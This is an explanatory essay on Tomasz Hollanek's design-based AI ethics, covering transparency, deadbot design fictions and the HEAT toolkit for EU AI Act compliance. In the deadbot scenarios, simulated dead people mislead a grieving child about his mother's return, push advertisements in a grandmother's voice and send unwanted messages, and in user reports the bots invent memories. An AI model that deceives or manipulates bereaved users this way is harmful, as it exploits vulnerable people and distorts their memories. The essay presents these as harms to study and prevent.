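# Tomasz Hollanek's critical and speculative design approach to AI ethics

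## Who Hollanek is and why he wants to join design with critique

Tomasz Hollanek is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who applies ideas from design theory to the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He studies the choices designers make about what a product shows, hides and requires of people, and whom those choices serve. The staff page of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Tomasz Hollanek* (2026), lists him as an Assistant Research Professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though Jesus College, Cambridge, still gives his earlier title of postdoctoral research fellow on its page *Dr Tomasz Hollanek*. He is also an affiliated lecturer in the university's computer science department, according to the AI & Society Institute's profile *Dr Tomasz Hollanek*. He currently studies the design of AI companions and of deadbots, which are AI simulations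 of dead people. He also works with companies and policy bodies on design standards, and he and his colleagues developed HEAT, a free web toolkit for complying with the European Union's AI Act. He runs projects on public understanding of AI with journalists and with civil society groups in Southeast Asia, Africa and South America.

### Four approaches to one machine

Hollanek defines his position against human-centred design, which starts from what a product's users need and tries to make the product easy and intuitive for them. This is the orthodox approach, and its international standard is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO reconfirmed in 2025. In *The Role of Designers in AI Ethics with Tomasz Hollanek*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Good Robot, Hollanek credits the cognitive scientist Donald Norman with starting the shift in focus, in the 1980s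 and early 1990s, from what technology can do to what people need from it. He objects that designers came to equate "good" with smooth and frictionless, when people sometimes ought to stop and think.

That describes much of the practice fairly, but the doctrine less so. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard also covers accessibility, sustainability and harm to users' health and safety. In *Human-Centered versus Humanity-Centered Design*, a chapter of his 2023 book, Norman explains that the term "human-centered" dates from the late 1980s, when the focus was mainly on individual people, and says he now wants designers to work for humanity and with whole communities. In *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, Gorichanaz (2024) argues that this wider programme is incoherent and prone to overreach, and prefers small, piecemeal improvements.

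Critical designers instead make things that lead people to question how products come about and whose interests they serve. In *Critical Design FAQ*, the British designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby call critical design an attitude more than a method and trace the name to Dunne's 1999 book *Hertzian Tales*. They call its opposite "affirmative design", which reinforces the status quo. They usually work through speculative design, making objects that are not meant for sale but raise questions about possible futures and the present. A working example is the Statistical Clock of 2007–2008, which they made with Michael Anastassiades. In *Speculative Everything*, they say they knew it had no market because people do not want the kind of reminders it gives. They wanted viewers to ask what would have to change before anyone needed such a clock.

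Design justice came out of community organising. Thirty designers, artists, technologists and organisers drafted its first principles at a Detroit workshop in 2015. Designers who follow these principles ask who benefits from a design, who is harmed and who takes part in making it, and they put marginalised groups at the centre. They give a design's impact on a community more weight than their own intentions, and they act as facilitators. Dunne and Raby, by contrast, still treat the designer as an author with an audience.

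An airport body scanner shows where these approaches differ. Sasha Costanza-Chock (2020), in *#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, describes passing through one in Detroit in 2017 as a nonbinary trans person. Before each scan, an officer must press a blue button for male or a pink one for female. The software compares the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that sex and marks any differences in yellow on the outline of a figure. For Costanza-Chock, "male" sets off an alert at the chest and "female" sets one off at the groin. This time the software marked the groin. A male officer volunteered to do the pat-down, but his colleague stopped him and asked what Costanza-Chock preferred.

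A human-centred designer asked to improve this scanner would probably watch the officer who works the controls. She might find little wrong, since two coloured buttons are quick to learn and hard to confuse. She could also count the traveller as a user, as the standard allows, but she would still be trying to make the scan go smoothly. A critical designer might make the scanner print a slip showing each traveller how far their body departs from the norm and who set that norm. A speculative designer could instead build a bathroom scanner that gives a family a normality score every morning, then ask visitors what sort of society would buy it.

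Someone applying design justice would start with the travellers who undergo most of the searches. Costanza-Chock names trans people, Black women whose hair officers search, Sikh men and Muslim women who wear head coverings, and disabled people with prostheses. These travellers would have a say over the buttons, and also over whether the scanner should exist, because Costanza-Chock thinks designers should sometimes refuse to build a system.

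Hollanek draws on all of this, and he uses "critical design" loosely enough to include feminist work on who gets to design. In an essay for Psyche on a human–silkworm collaboration, he went further and proposed treating animals and algorithms as full partners in engineering.

### Design as a way of hiding things

Hollanek makes his founding argument in *AI transparency: a matter of reconciling design with critique*, which *AI & Society* published online in 2020 and in an issue in 2023. In the late 2010s, several expert groups, including one convened by the European Commission, had called for AI that people could explain and audit. Hollanek does not object to this demand, but he disputes the assumption behind it that transparency is a feature engineers can add to a product like any other.

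Hollanek begins with three ways AI is opaque. Some companies sell ordinary data analysis, done partly by people, as AI. Others use machine learning without showing it in the interface; Hollanek cites a 2017 finding that only 24% of US college students realised Facebook automatically prioritises certain posts. Deep learning systems are hard for even their makers to follow, because they optimise over far more dimensions than a person can reason about. Each of these problems has a partial remedy. For example, a platform could label an algorithmic feed as a shop labels food, and researchers at MIT built a network that displays its intermediate steps as it answers questions about a picture. Hollanek thinks such remedies leave a deeper problem untouched, and he turns to the philosopher Vilém Flusser to address it.

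Flusser held that all design involves trickery, and gave the example of a carpet. The weaver's knots cover the warp, the threads that hold the carpet together, so a person standing on it sees the pattern but not the threads or the work. Hollanek generalises from this example that designers direct attention towards what an object is for and away from its materials and the labour that went into it. This benefits users, because drivers, for example, don't want to think about the gearbox while driving.

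Flusser describes an object as an obstacle that people use to remove other obstacles. Somebody solves a problem and stores the solution in an object. Later designers use the object as a template, and eventually they stop noticing that it contains a decision. Assumptions about gender or race can therefore pass from one product to the next without anyone choosing them again. For example, the scanner has two buttons because somebody decided that bodies come in two kinds, and the officer operating it has no occasion to question that decision. Automation adds more layers, and Hollanek concludes that "transparency by design" asks designers to reverse what they have always done.

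As a theory of all design, this is shaky. Flusser argues largely from word origins and from examples that suit him, and some makers openly publish their source code or print the recipe on the packet. Templates carry knowledge as well as prejudice, and Gorichanaz recommends a patterns-based approach, following the architect Christopher Alexander, as the humble alternative to grand schemes. But Hollanek needs only a weaker claim that seems right, namely that people can use complex products without knowing how others made them, and that they inherit old decisions along with the convenience.

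### Why opening the box is not enough

Hollanek argues that taking a device apart is not enough to reveal the labour and past decisions its design hides. A person can see every component and still learn nothing about whose interests the device serves. He points to the artist Todd McLellan, who photographs dismantled objects with their parts laid out. The neatly arranged parts of a smartphone explain very little, and Hollanek calls this "apparent transparency".

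He also wants critique, by which he means a family of methods from Critical Theory, a tradition of social thought in which theorists look for the power relations behind things people take for granted. The critic examines an object to find how it reflects an economic and social order and who suffers under that order, in order to change it.

His best illustration is *Anatomy of an AI System*, a 2018 project in which Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler mapped the Amazon Echo, a voice-operated speaker. Their large diagram shows the hardware, software and data alongside the human labour and natural resources that the system consumes. A household that asks the speaker for the weather is at one end of a chain that includes workers it will never meet. Taking the device apart would reveal its microphones, loudspeaker and circuit boards, and an explanation of its software could show why it misheard a word,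 but neither would reveal those workers.

The map supports Hollanek's point, but it does not settle whom the Echo serves. A list of everyone who contributes to a product becomes evidence of exploitation only when a critic adds facts about wages and conditions and a view about what is fair, which another critic might not share. Crawford and Joler also had to know a good deal about how the Echo works before they could draw the map.

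Another of Hollanek's examples depends even more clearly on technical work. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, wrote a program that tracked which videos the site recommended. His results suggested that YouTube systematically favoured divisive and conspiratorial clips. He measured the recommendations without seeing the code that produced them, and his measurements gave critics evidence to use in their arguments.

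### What remains for technical explanation

Hollanek argues that only transparency arising from critique can help people make technology that is "less deceptive and more just". The word "only" is hard to defend, because Costanza-Chock's case against the scanner rests on the technical fact that the button determines which norm the software applies. Without that fact, we would know about the humiliating search but not what caused it.

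He also broadens the meaning of "transparency". He notes that a user wants a sense of what a system is doing, while a regulator wants to audit a decision in detail. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) also separates transparency of a system from transparency of the process that produced it. Hollanek adds the question of whose interests the system serves, which the other kinds of transparency don't settle. A benefits office could publish every line of a cruel scoring rule, and a hospital could do a great deal of good with a neural network that nobody fully understands. If "transparency" covers both how a system works and whose interests it serves, a company can present progress on the first as progress on the second, which is the confusion that worries him.

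The expert groups wanted transparency for the sake of ethical AI, so Hollanek can fairly ask whether technical openness would achieve that. He also accepts that specific problems such as algorithmic bias can have specific solutions in policy, engineering standards or education. On a modest reading of his argument, then, technical explanation is necessary but not sufficient. A woman refused a loan needs to know which facts counted against her, and a map of mines and warehouses won't tell her. She may also want to know why the lender collects those facts, which the engineer's explanation doesn't cover.

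There is a little evidence on what happens when developers have to reflect as they build. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2020) followed teams of novice developers who had to use RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step method for ethical decisions. The teams disliked it, and one called the diagram it required a waste of time and effort. They left a record of their reasoning, which made the process more transparent but not the systems, and they passed over the usual questions about black boxes. RESOLVEDD is a decision procedure, very different from Critical Theory, and experienced developers might have done better. Still, Hollanek's proposal needs to explain how developers' reflection would change the product, and the 2020 paper doesn't explain this.

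### Critique on the payroll

Hollanek does see a related difficulty, because by 2020 large companies had begun to employ critics of a sort. Microsoft set up its Aether Committee in 2016 and DeepMind an ethics team in 2017, while smaller firms could hire consultants to look for bias. He asks whether this can lead to "anything more than design that anticipates critique". The worry is that a company learns from its ethicists which complaints to expect and adjusts the product to avoid them, without changing the business behind it. He adds that critique may have to come from outside to be genuine.

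He leaves this open and calls for research. He observes that critiques of gender and race had already entered parts of the industry through auditing services, and that a critique of the industry's own business model would be far harder to introduce. Yet he places responsibility primarily with designers, who should become aware of their own habits, including their preference for anything that feels like progress. This is odd, because if the problem is how a company makes its money, a self-aware designer on its staff still cannot change that. Dunne and Raby say more bluntly in *Speculative Everything* that people often overestimate the power of design and that protests and boycotts may achieve more.

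Other designers have a more practical objection, that critical design is elitist and of little use to anyone with a product to ship. Hollanek himself reports this objection on *The Good Robot*, explaining that critical designers rejected industry standards, and sometimes usability, and so ended up making things for galleries and taking on the art world's hierarchies. In human–computer interaction, Jeffrey and Shaowen Bardzell's *What is "critical" about Critical Design?* (2013), which *Let's Talk Futures* (2025) lists among its references, argued that the approach's central concepts were unclear and hard for others to adopt. In graphic design, Print's *Critical Omissions* noted how tight-knit the critical circle looked, with one designer selecting his like-minded colleagues for a published survey.

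Dunne and Raby anticipated some of this. They insist that critical design is not art and must stay close to everyday life, since viewers will dismiss anything too strange, and they warn that it could decline into "sophisticated design entertainment". The Royal College of Art, where they taught, claims to have influenced design practice through exhibitions, conferences, the press and collaboration with companies. The college has an interest in showing its own impact, and most of these examples are ways of displaying work, but the collaboration with companies counts against the charge that nothing left the gallery.

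Hollanek makes a concession in his reply on the podcast. He says designers should "see design as a form of compromise" and look for interruptions that make people think without driving them away. This makes critical design far more usable, but it fits awkwardly with the 2020 paper, where he worried that critique from within industry might be "necessarily a compromise" and therefore one more step in production. He does not say how a designer would tell a good compromise from one that abandons the critique.

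For the designers themselves, Hollanek draws on Philip Agre, who trained in AI and in the 1990s called for a "critical technical practice". Agre thought computer scientists should read the humanities without translating them into technical terms, until they noticed what their training had taught them to count as knowledge. Hollanek calls the result epistemic humility and tries to teach it to computer science students at Cambridge. He concedes that a product team in industry may not want a reading list, and that someone therefore has to turn the theory into a form the team can use.

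## Inventing products to find harms: the deadbot scenarios

A product team can look for harms by writing a story about a product that does not exist. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, his colleague at the Leverhulme Centre, wrote three stories about imaginary companies that sell deadbots and derived rules for real companies from each.

Real companies were already offering simulations of the dead. For a small fee, Project December lets a customer exchange text messages with a simulation of anyone, living or dead. It drew public attention in 2021 because a man had used it to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model ran the service, reportedly withdrew access over its safety guidelines, and Project December came back with its own technology. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska could find only one policy document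 that addressed simulating the dead, OpenAI's usage policy, and it did so indirectly.

### A product inside a story

Design fiction is a kind of speculative design in which an invented product appears inside a story. The writer Bruce Sterling defined it as the use of "diegetic prototypes" to suspend disbelief about change, where "diegetic" means belonging to the world of the story. If a character in a film unlocks her front door by humming, and nobody around her finds this odd, the lock is a diegetic prototype. The audience accepts the lock for the moment and can start to wonder what happens when she has a cold. A design fiction needs characters who live with the product long enough to run into trouble, whereas Dunne and Raby's Statistical Clock could be shown in a gallery without a plot.

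Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska first divide the people involved into three roles. The data donor is the person whose messages, emails or recordings go into the deadbot, whether or not that person agreed. The data recipient holds this material after the donor's death, usually because the donor sent it to them. The service interactant is the person meant to talk to the deadbot. A daughter who uploads her father's texts so that she can talk to a deadbot of him is both recipient and interactant. If she makes the deadbot for her brother instead, he is the interactant.

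Most designers would call the person they design for the "end user". Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska avoid the term because data donors and recipients use these services too. For example, a dying man can order his own deadbot and never speak to it. The term would also draw attention to the living customer and away from the person whose data the company uses to build the product.

For each scenario, Hollanek and his co-author invented a service with a name, tagline, purpose, data source and business model. Hollanek drew a website for one service, a Facebook advertisement for another and a phone lock screen full of notifications for the third. They included only products that a company could already have built and legally sold. They followed a family's use of each service until something went wrong, then named the ethical issue and wrote rules for the provider. The business model often matters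 more than the AI, and in two of the three stories the company causes harm by doing what it agreed to do.

### An advertisement in a dead woman's voice

MaNana makes deadbots of grandmothers for company and entertainment, under the tagline "Be the favorite grandkid – forever." Bianca, thirty-five, lost her grandmother Laura seven years ago. They were close, and they often called and texted after Bianca moved abroad for work. Bianca no longer grieves but misses Laura, so she decides to try MaNana after seeing an advertisement on Instagram. She can't afford fifty euros a month and chooses the free version, which puts occasional advertisements into the deadbot's messages and calls. She uploads Laura's old texts and voice messages.

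At first Bianca is impressed by how the deadbot reproduces Laura's accent and dialect on the phone, and even her usual typing errors in texts. One evening, after the free trial of the premium version has ended, she calls the deadbot while making spaghetti carbonara from Laura's recipe, and Laura's voice advises her to order a portion from a delivery service. Laura would never have suggested this. Bianca starts to see the deadbot as a puppet of big corporations, and feels that she has disrespected her grandmother's memory. Paying for the ad-free version wouldn't help now. She would like to say goodbye to the deadbot in some fitting way, but MaNana only lets customers delete their accounts, which doesn't remove the deadbot.

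The authors appeal to dignity rather than to Bianca's distress, because a standard based on wellbeing would leave out Laura, the data donor, who can't feel distress. They think people keep their dignity after death, but admit that some scholars of human rights and medical ethics find the concept too vague to use. It does at least make sense of Bianca's guilt, since she thinks she has wronged Laura and would be mistaken if only the living counted.

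While a customer is building a deadbot, the company should therefore ask questions that prompt the customer to consider the donor's wishes, such as whether they ever discussed how the donor wanted to be remembered. Companies should also retire deadbots in a dignified way, both when the data recipient asks and after a long period without use, much as Google deletes accounts after at least two years of inactivity. In a University of Cambridge statement, Hollanek suggested that this might mean a digital funeral.

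Neither rule addresses the carbonara advertisement. Bianca could have answered every question thoughtfully and still heard it. The paper describes advertising as a threat to Laura's dignity, but its recommendations don't include a ban. In the university's statement, Hollanek asks for design protocols that prevent such advertising.

In 2018 the philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi proposed stricter rules. They compared a person's data to a corpse and argued, drawing on the museum profession's code for human remains, that companies must not use it solely for profit. They would also forbid re-creating relatives and friends who had not consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska agree that companies should encourage people to give or refuse consent while they are alive, but they consider a ban unfeasible, partly because a company would struggle to verify what the dead person had wanted.

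This reason is fairly weak. A company can't verify Bianca's answers either. And MaNana openly sells deadbots made without the grandmother's consent, so a regulator could act against the company without checking anyone's wishes. A better objection is that Laura died before most people had heard of deadbots. A ban would rule out deadbots of everyone in her position, including those who would have liked the idea.

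### A child and a warning label

Paren't is for children who have lost a parent. Anna, who is terminally ill, uploads her messages, photos and recordings. She trains the deadbot by talking to it and adjusting its stories. After her funeral, her husband John tells their eight-year-old son Sam that his mother has gone to a better place but that he can chat with her online whenever he wants. This seems to comfort Sam. John doesn't notice that the deadbot corrects Sam when he refers to his mother in the past tense and has begun to describe an upcoming meeting in person.

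Anna consented, and both parents meant well, so a rule about the donor's wishes would not have protected Sam. To support their worry, the authors cite Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist who studied children with digital toys for more than thirty years and found them ready to treat a Tamagotchi as "alive enough" to befriend. They also cite the psychologist Jesse Bering, whose team found that even very young children believe the mind can survive the body's death. Neither studied deadbots, and the authors say that the consequences for a grieving child are unknown.

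They conclude that companies should offer deadbots only to adults and give these users "meaningful transparency". Users should know that they are talking to an AI, understand roughly how it works, and see a warning about the risks before they begin, like the seizure warnings on some films. This is much narrower than the transparency Hollanek wanted in 2020, which included whose interests a system serves. The comparison with seizure warnings is also generous, because doctors know what flashing lights can do to people with photosensitive epilepsy, but nobody can yet write an equally informed warning about deadbots and depression.

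Nora Freya Lindemann, who works on the ethics of deadbots, proposed in 2022 that regulators treat them as medical devices. As *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) summarizes her proposal, companies would have to prove deadbots safe and effective before people used them widely. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska find this too narrow, because it covers only deadbots that help people process grief, and too restrictive. They are right that it would miss MaNana, which sells entertainment to a woman who has finished grieving. But it would cover Paren't, and the gap is a reason to add a second rule for products like MaNana. Whether Lindemann's proposal is too restrictive depends on how much good deadbots do, which Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska don't try to estimate.

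### Messages nobody asked for

In the third story Henry, who is sixty-seven and in palliative care, secretly uses a service called Stay to make a deadbot of himself so that his grandchildren can know him better. He names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as service interactants without asking them. A few days after his funeral, each gets an email with a link. Simon ignores it and gets a barrage of reminders, including emails the deadbot generates. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting, then exhausting, and eventually asks the company to deactivate the deadbot. The company refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance.

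The plot depends on that payment. In the story, the dead man's contract binds two people who never signed it. In the paper's summary of the product, however, the interactants pay a monthly subscription, so Rebecca could have stopped paying.

In response, "Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars" proposes a principle of mutual consent. The donor and the service interactant should both agree, and the company should obtain the interactant's explicit consent before introducing the deadbot. Except for those of historical public figures, deadbots should be confined to dedicated platforms, kept off social media, and send no notifications elsewhere. Companies should also plan opt-out protocols so that someone who wants to stop can do so with a sense of closure.

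This would have spared Simon the barrage, but it does less for Rebecca, who wants the deadbot deleted. Opting out ends only her own contact with it. The paper provides for deletion after long disuse or at the request of the data recipient who created the deadbot, but Henry created this one himself. Rebecca's children might also want to keep it. Spitale and Germani, who set stricter conditions for an acceptable deadbot, include stewardship by the family or estate, which at least makes someone responsible for the decision.

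Mutual consent is also in tension with the first story, because taken literally it would forbid Laura's deadbot, which Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska decline to do. Spitale and Germani read them as requiring informed consent from the donor, or at least permission from the next of kin. But for people in Laura's position, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska ask only for prompts to the person who holds the data. Spitale and Germani themselves want evidence that the person intended, before dying, to have a deadbot made, and they want the deadbot to have very little ability to act on its own.

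### Stories and maps

In *Generative Ghosts* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind and Jed Brubaker of the University of Colorado Boulder map the choices open to a designer of the same technology. Their seven dimensions include who authorised the deadbot, whether it was in use before the death, whether it speaks as the dead person or about them, and whether it keeps learning or stops at a cutoff date. They also imagine deadbots that could carry out tasks or take part in the economy. They consider benefits alongside risks, and point to earlier research in which digital legacies helped people grieve and keep a connection with the dead. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska allow their characters some early comfort, but every story turns out badly, so their readers have little idea what a good deadbot would be like.

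A map has a different weakness: it doesn't show anyone getting upset. A team using one might choose a deadbot authorised by the dead person as the more respectful option and never think of Simon, whom the story makes hard to miss.

Even so, the three roles don't cover everyone affected in some real cases. Spitale and Germani describe how fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an AI avatar of him without his parents' permission. His parents, who had not supplied the data and were not the intended audience, said the video "exposed scars". In Arizona in 2025, the family of Chris Pelkey, who was shot dead in a road-rage incident, made an avatar of him that gave a statement at the sentencing. The judge praised it and imposed the maximum sentence. It is unclear whether the avatar affected the sentence, but the defendant had more at stake than any user and fits none of the roles. Morris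 and Brubaker refer to the "deceased" and the "bereaved", but say they also want to consider society at large.

### What companies have done since

A fictional scenario can show that a harm is possible and who would suffer it. Researchers have to study real products and their users to find out how often the harm occurs or whether a safeguard works.

The advertising scenario was a good guess. In NPR's *AI deadbots are persuasive and researchers say they're primed for monetization*, Alex Quinn, who runs the parent company of the deadbot maker StoryFile, rejected the idea of a simulated grandmother endorsing products. But he was "absolutely interested" in commercial breaks during conversations, and said companies could instruct avatars to find out what customers like, such as their favourite athlete. Under this plan, the simulated Laura would not have mentioned carbonara to Bianca, but she might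 have learned a good deal from Bianca that an advertiser wanted to know. Two other deadbot companies, HereAfter and Project December, charge their customers fees.

In December 2025, Meta obtained a patent on a system that could keep a dead user's account active. According to Lerner David's *AI to Die for*, the system would train a model on the person's past activity, on and off the platform, and respond to living people's posts. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want to keep such systems off social media. Munis (2026), in *Want to live forever?*, reports that Meta has "no plans to move forward with this example", and that Microsoft said much the same about a chatbot patent it filed in 2017. Engineers at both companies thought of the product, which is some evidence that the scenarios were realistic, but not that anyone has suffered from it. Some firms intend their deadbots for much shorter use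 than Henry's twenty years. Seance AI's, Undark (2024) reported, is meant to give people closure.

### What users report

Most of what researchers know about users comes from small studies. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for at least a month, and most reported emotional relief. One felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said that talking to the deadbot felt like forgiveness, although she knew it wasn't real.

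In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment based on one of Morris and Brubaker's dimensions. Sixteen bereaved people, ten of whom chose a grandparent, chatted with two deadbots for about twenty minutes each, in random order. One spoke as the dead person and the other about them. A researcher with his camera off passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited the replies. Participants mostly found the first-person version more vivid and comforting, although one preferred the other because it "felt less like impersonating". According to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, all sixteen said they would use the technology again, but almost all feared how it might affect grieving relatives.

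These results count against any suggestion that deadbots are simply harmful. But they are little evidence about the characters in the scenarios, because Simon would never have signed up for such a study and Sam is too young to take part. Li and Lan recruited on social media among people who discuss digital mourning, and Manning and colleagues watched each person for a single session with a facilitator present. One of Li and Lan's interviewees was a minor, a seventeen-year-old who talked to a simulated celebrity.

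The interviews also revealed that deadbots can interfere with how users remember the dead, a harm that appears in none of the three stories. A woman showed her grandmother's deadbot an old photograph and received a detailed reply about a windy day and a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the software had invented it. Another user was gradually losing her memories of her father's sternness, and didn't want them back. Beauchemin (2026), in *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age.’*, describes Rebecca Nolan, who trained a bot on her late father's recordings and fought with it about a camping trip that never happened. She used to imagine conversations with him, and now feels that he "lives inside of a computer". She regrets making the bot. Nolan chose to build it and knew what it was, so neither mutual consent nor a label would have prevented this.

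The rules may also miss many deadbots. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska address their recommendations to companies that specialise in re-creating the dead, but 17 of Li and Lan's 26 users had made their deadbots with Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot may not know that a customer is using it to simulate a dead relative.

Transparency is the safeguard that has come closest to being tested. Manning and colleagues told participants that the deadbots were simulations and introduced them to the operator. In several sessions, people still addressed the third-person version as "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as speaking about their relative. One participant explained that she didn't see the chatbot as a person but still said "you". Labelling a deadbot as a simulation evidently doesn't stop people from addressing it as the dead relative,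 though they may still understand what it is. None of these researchers tested a risk warning, a digital funeral or a set of questions about the donor's wishes.

There is even less clinical evidence. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 articles and found reductions in grief and depressive symptoms, but the review included online therapy and support groups, so the reductions can't be attributed to deadbots. It is also unclear how many people want a deadbot. In a survey of more than 6,000 bereaved adults by Empathy, a company that sells bereavement services, 23% were comfortable with AI re-creating a loved one's voice. In Aarhus University's *Conversations with the dead*, researchers are now interviewing users and trying to measure how common deadbots are.

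## Turning ethics theory into a working tool: the EU AI Act toolkit

Product teams usually encounter AI ethics through toolkits. Hollanek uses the word for any document, product or website meant to improve AI's social effects by changing how people design, deploy or govern it. He says on The Good Robot that companies and academics have made so many toolkits that studying them has become a sub-genre of AI ethics research. In *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, Hollanek (2024) reviewed these studies to find out why the toolkits change so little.

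### Why most toolkits change little

He found that toolkit makers keep leaving out certain values, notably solidarity and environmental sustainability. They also reduce ethics to a checklist of actions for engineers. When they borrow more critical methods, they drop the politics that made those methods effective. In participatory design, for example, the people a product affects help to design it. Without the politics, a company can hold a workshop with local residents, change nothing and still describe the product as co-designed, a practice critics call participation-washing.

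Other researchers have found similar gaps. Portegies, Hajri and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI ethics*, analysed 87 ethics tools and found that their makers emphasised some principles far more than others. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, studied 27 toolkits and found little guidance on power inside organisations. An engineer might learn from such a toolkit how to measure unfairness in her product, but not what to do if her manager wants to ship it anyway.

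Hollanek prefers a smaller group of toolkits that draw on feminist theory, posthumanism and critical design. Their makers, he says, try to bring people together instead of collecting more tools. They expect a team to talk to affected communities and civil society organisations, and they advise on how to do this without exploiting participants. SUPERRR's *The Feminist Tech Card Deck*, for example, has cards with quotes and questions linked to twelve principles. Players draw a card and discuss their answers, and they can add their own principles on blank cards.

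Hollanek compared what these toolkits contain, not what happened to products after teams used them. He also says that practising AI ethicists hardly ever mention the feminist and critical toolkits, so there is little reason yet to think that a card deck changes a product more than a checklist does. He and his colleagues accept that toolkits also fail partly because developers rarely use them. Many developers don't know the toolkits exist, and others find them too long or too far from their work. If this is the main problem, developers need something shorter and easier, whereas Hollanek's critique calls for something more demanding. His team tried to meet both needs with HEAT.

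### Spaces in place of a checklist

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a legal reason to use a toolkit. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage the system's risks, govern its data, document this work and monitor the system after release. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters as high-risk. HEAT guides product managers through these duties, but its makers interpret them using feminist, anti-racist, disability and environmental approaches, which they call "pro-justice".

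Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues first planned the toolkit as a series of phases for teams to complete in order (*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice*, 2025). Their advisers pointed out that a system's effects keep changing after release, so the researchers replaced the phases with seven "spaces" that teams revisit. These cover the business and its principles, impact and risk, stakeholder engagement, user-centred design, data governance, model governance, and "evaluation and care" after release. For example, when a team describes its data in the data governance space, the toolkit prompts it to return to the impact and risk space and update its list of possible harms.

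Each space consists of tasks, and each task comes with a reason for doing it, instructions and a note of who should take part. Most tasks include a form, and the team can download the completed forms as a PDF for its compliance records or a future audit.

The toolkit therefore keeps user-centred design as one space, alongside another for stakeholders who may never use the product. This position is milder than Hollanek's criticism of human-centred design might suggest. He and his colleagues still want interfaces that people can understand, but they don't expect good interfaces to protect everyone a system affects.

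### A hiring tool, from idea to complaint

Suppose a small company wants to sell software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The Act requires its product manager to document what the system is for. HEAT's makers want her to first justify using AI. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks this involves. She defines the problem and considers whether inequality contributes to it, then explains what the AI would do. She compares the AI with the best existing methods, including non-technical ones, and looks up criticisms of similar systems and past incidents.

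She might discover that the warehouse receives thousands of applications because workers keep leaving, and that they leave because managers announce shifts the night before. Ranking software won't fix that. HEAT includes "exit doors" for such cases, with real examples of companies that decided against AI, including one that chose not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product.

The Act doesn't require this justification, and in HEAT the company judges its own answer. A start-up whose only product is CV-ranking software will find it very hard to conclude that nobody needs it. Abandoning the product is a more realistic option for a company that has something else to build.

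If she continues, she has to identify the risks to people's rights, which the Act does require. She then lists the people and organisations involved in HEAT's stakeholder space. Recruiters would use the software, employers would buy it, and it would rank applicants. Regulators and civil society organisations have an indirect interest. As with the deadbot roles, this separates the user from other people with a lot at stake, such as applicants who could be turned down for a job because of software they never see.

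The manager also decides how much influence to give these people. In consultation, she might interview applicants, as product teams already interview users, and then make the decisions herself. Inclusion would give applicants some control over the result. They could, for instance, stop the software from penalising employment gaps. In collaboration, a jobseekers' organisation would work with the company over a long period and help decide what the software was for.

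HEAT's makers warn about participation-washing and tell companies to pay outside participants. They also give the team questions to consider, including whether the process allows disagreement and whether people could refuse to take part without harm. A jobseeker, for example, might reasonably worry that refusing would hurt her chances if the company inviting her was about to rank her application.

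The Act doesn't require any of this engagement, and Article 95 only encourages companies to commit to it voluntarily. Hollanek and colleagues argue that protecting human dignity and other fundamental rights might still require giving stakeholders a say in the design. That is a reasonable ethical argument, but a company's lawyer would probably reply that Article 95 leaves the choice to the company.

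EU data protection law already requires consent to be clear and affirmative where a company relies on it. Hollanek and colleagues compare this with the European Court of Human Rights' 2003 approach to sexual consent, under which the absence of a "no" does not amount to a "yes". They think consent is weak whenever one side has much more power. The comparison is jarring, but the point fits recruitment well, since someone who badly needs a job will agree to almost any terms. The team suggests that companies draft user agreements together with the people who will have to accept them.

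Article 16 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to comply with the accessibility requirements in two existing EU directives. Hollanek and colleagues make the Act sound weaker than it is by describing accessibility as apparently voluntary, again because of Article 95. HEAT adds practical help by teaching its users how design can itself disable people, and why they should test a product with people of different abilities.

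Finally, an applicant who thinks the software has treated her unfairly can complain under the Act to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules. The Act also gives her a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it doesn't guarantee compensation. HEAT's makers recommend that the company also appoint a Complaint Oversight Officer and let people complain to it directly, get a response and seek redress. They draw on the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed, who argues that institutions often dismiss a complaint by treating the person who makes it as a complainer.

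Complaining directly to the officer would be quicker for many applicants than going to a regulator, but the officer would work for the company they were complaining about. Outsiders may also struggle to find out what the company promised. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *In-depth EU AI Toolkit* page proposed a section of the site where citizens could read companies' documents, but the design paper describes only a PDF that the company can choose to share.

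### The environment as a user

The Act also leaves most environmental work voluntary. Providers of high-risk systems can choose to assess and reduce their environmental impact, and Article 112 raises the possibility of stricter rules later. HEAT includes methods for calculating a model's carbon footprint and analysing its impact over its life cycle.

The toolkit also includes an optional speculative design exercise. Designers often write "personas", short profiles of imaginary users, to keep real users in mind. In this exercise, a team rethinks its product with the environment as an "unimaginable user persona".

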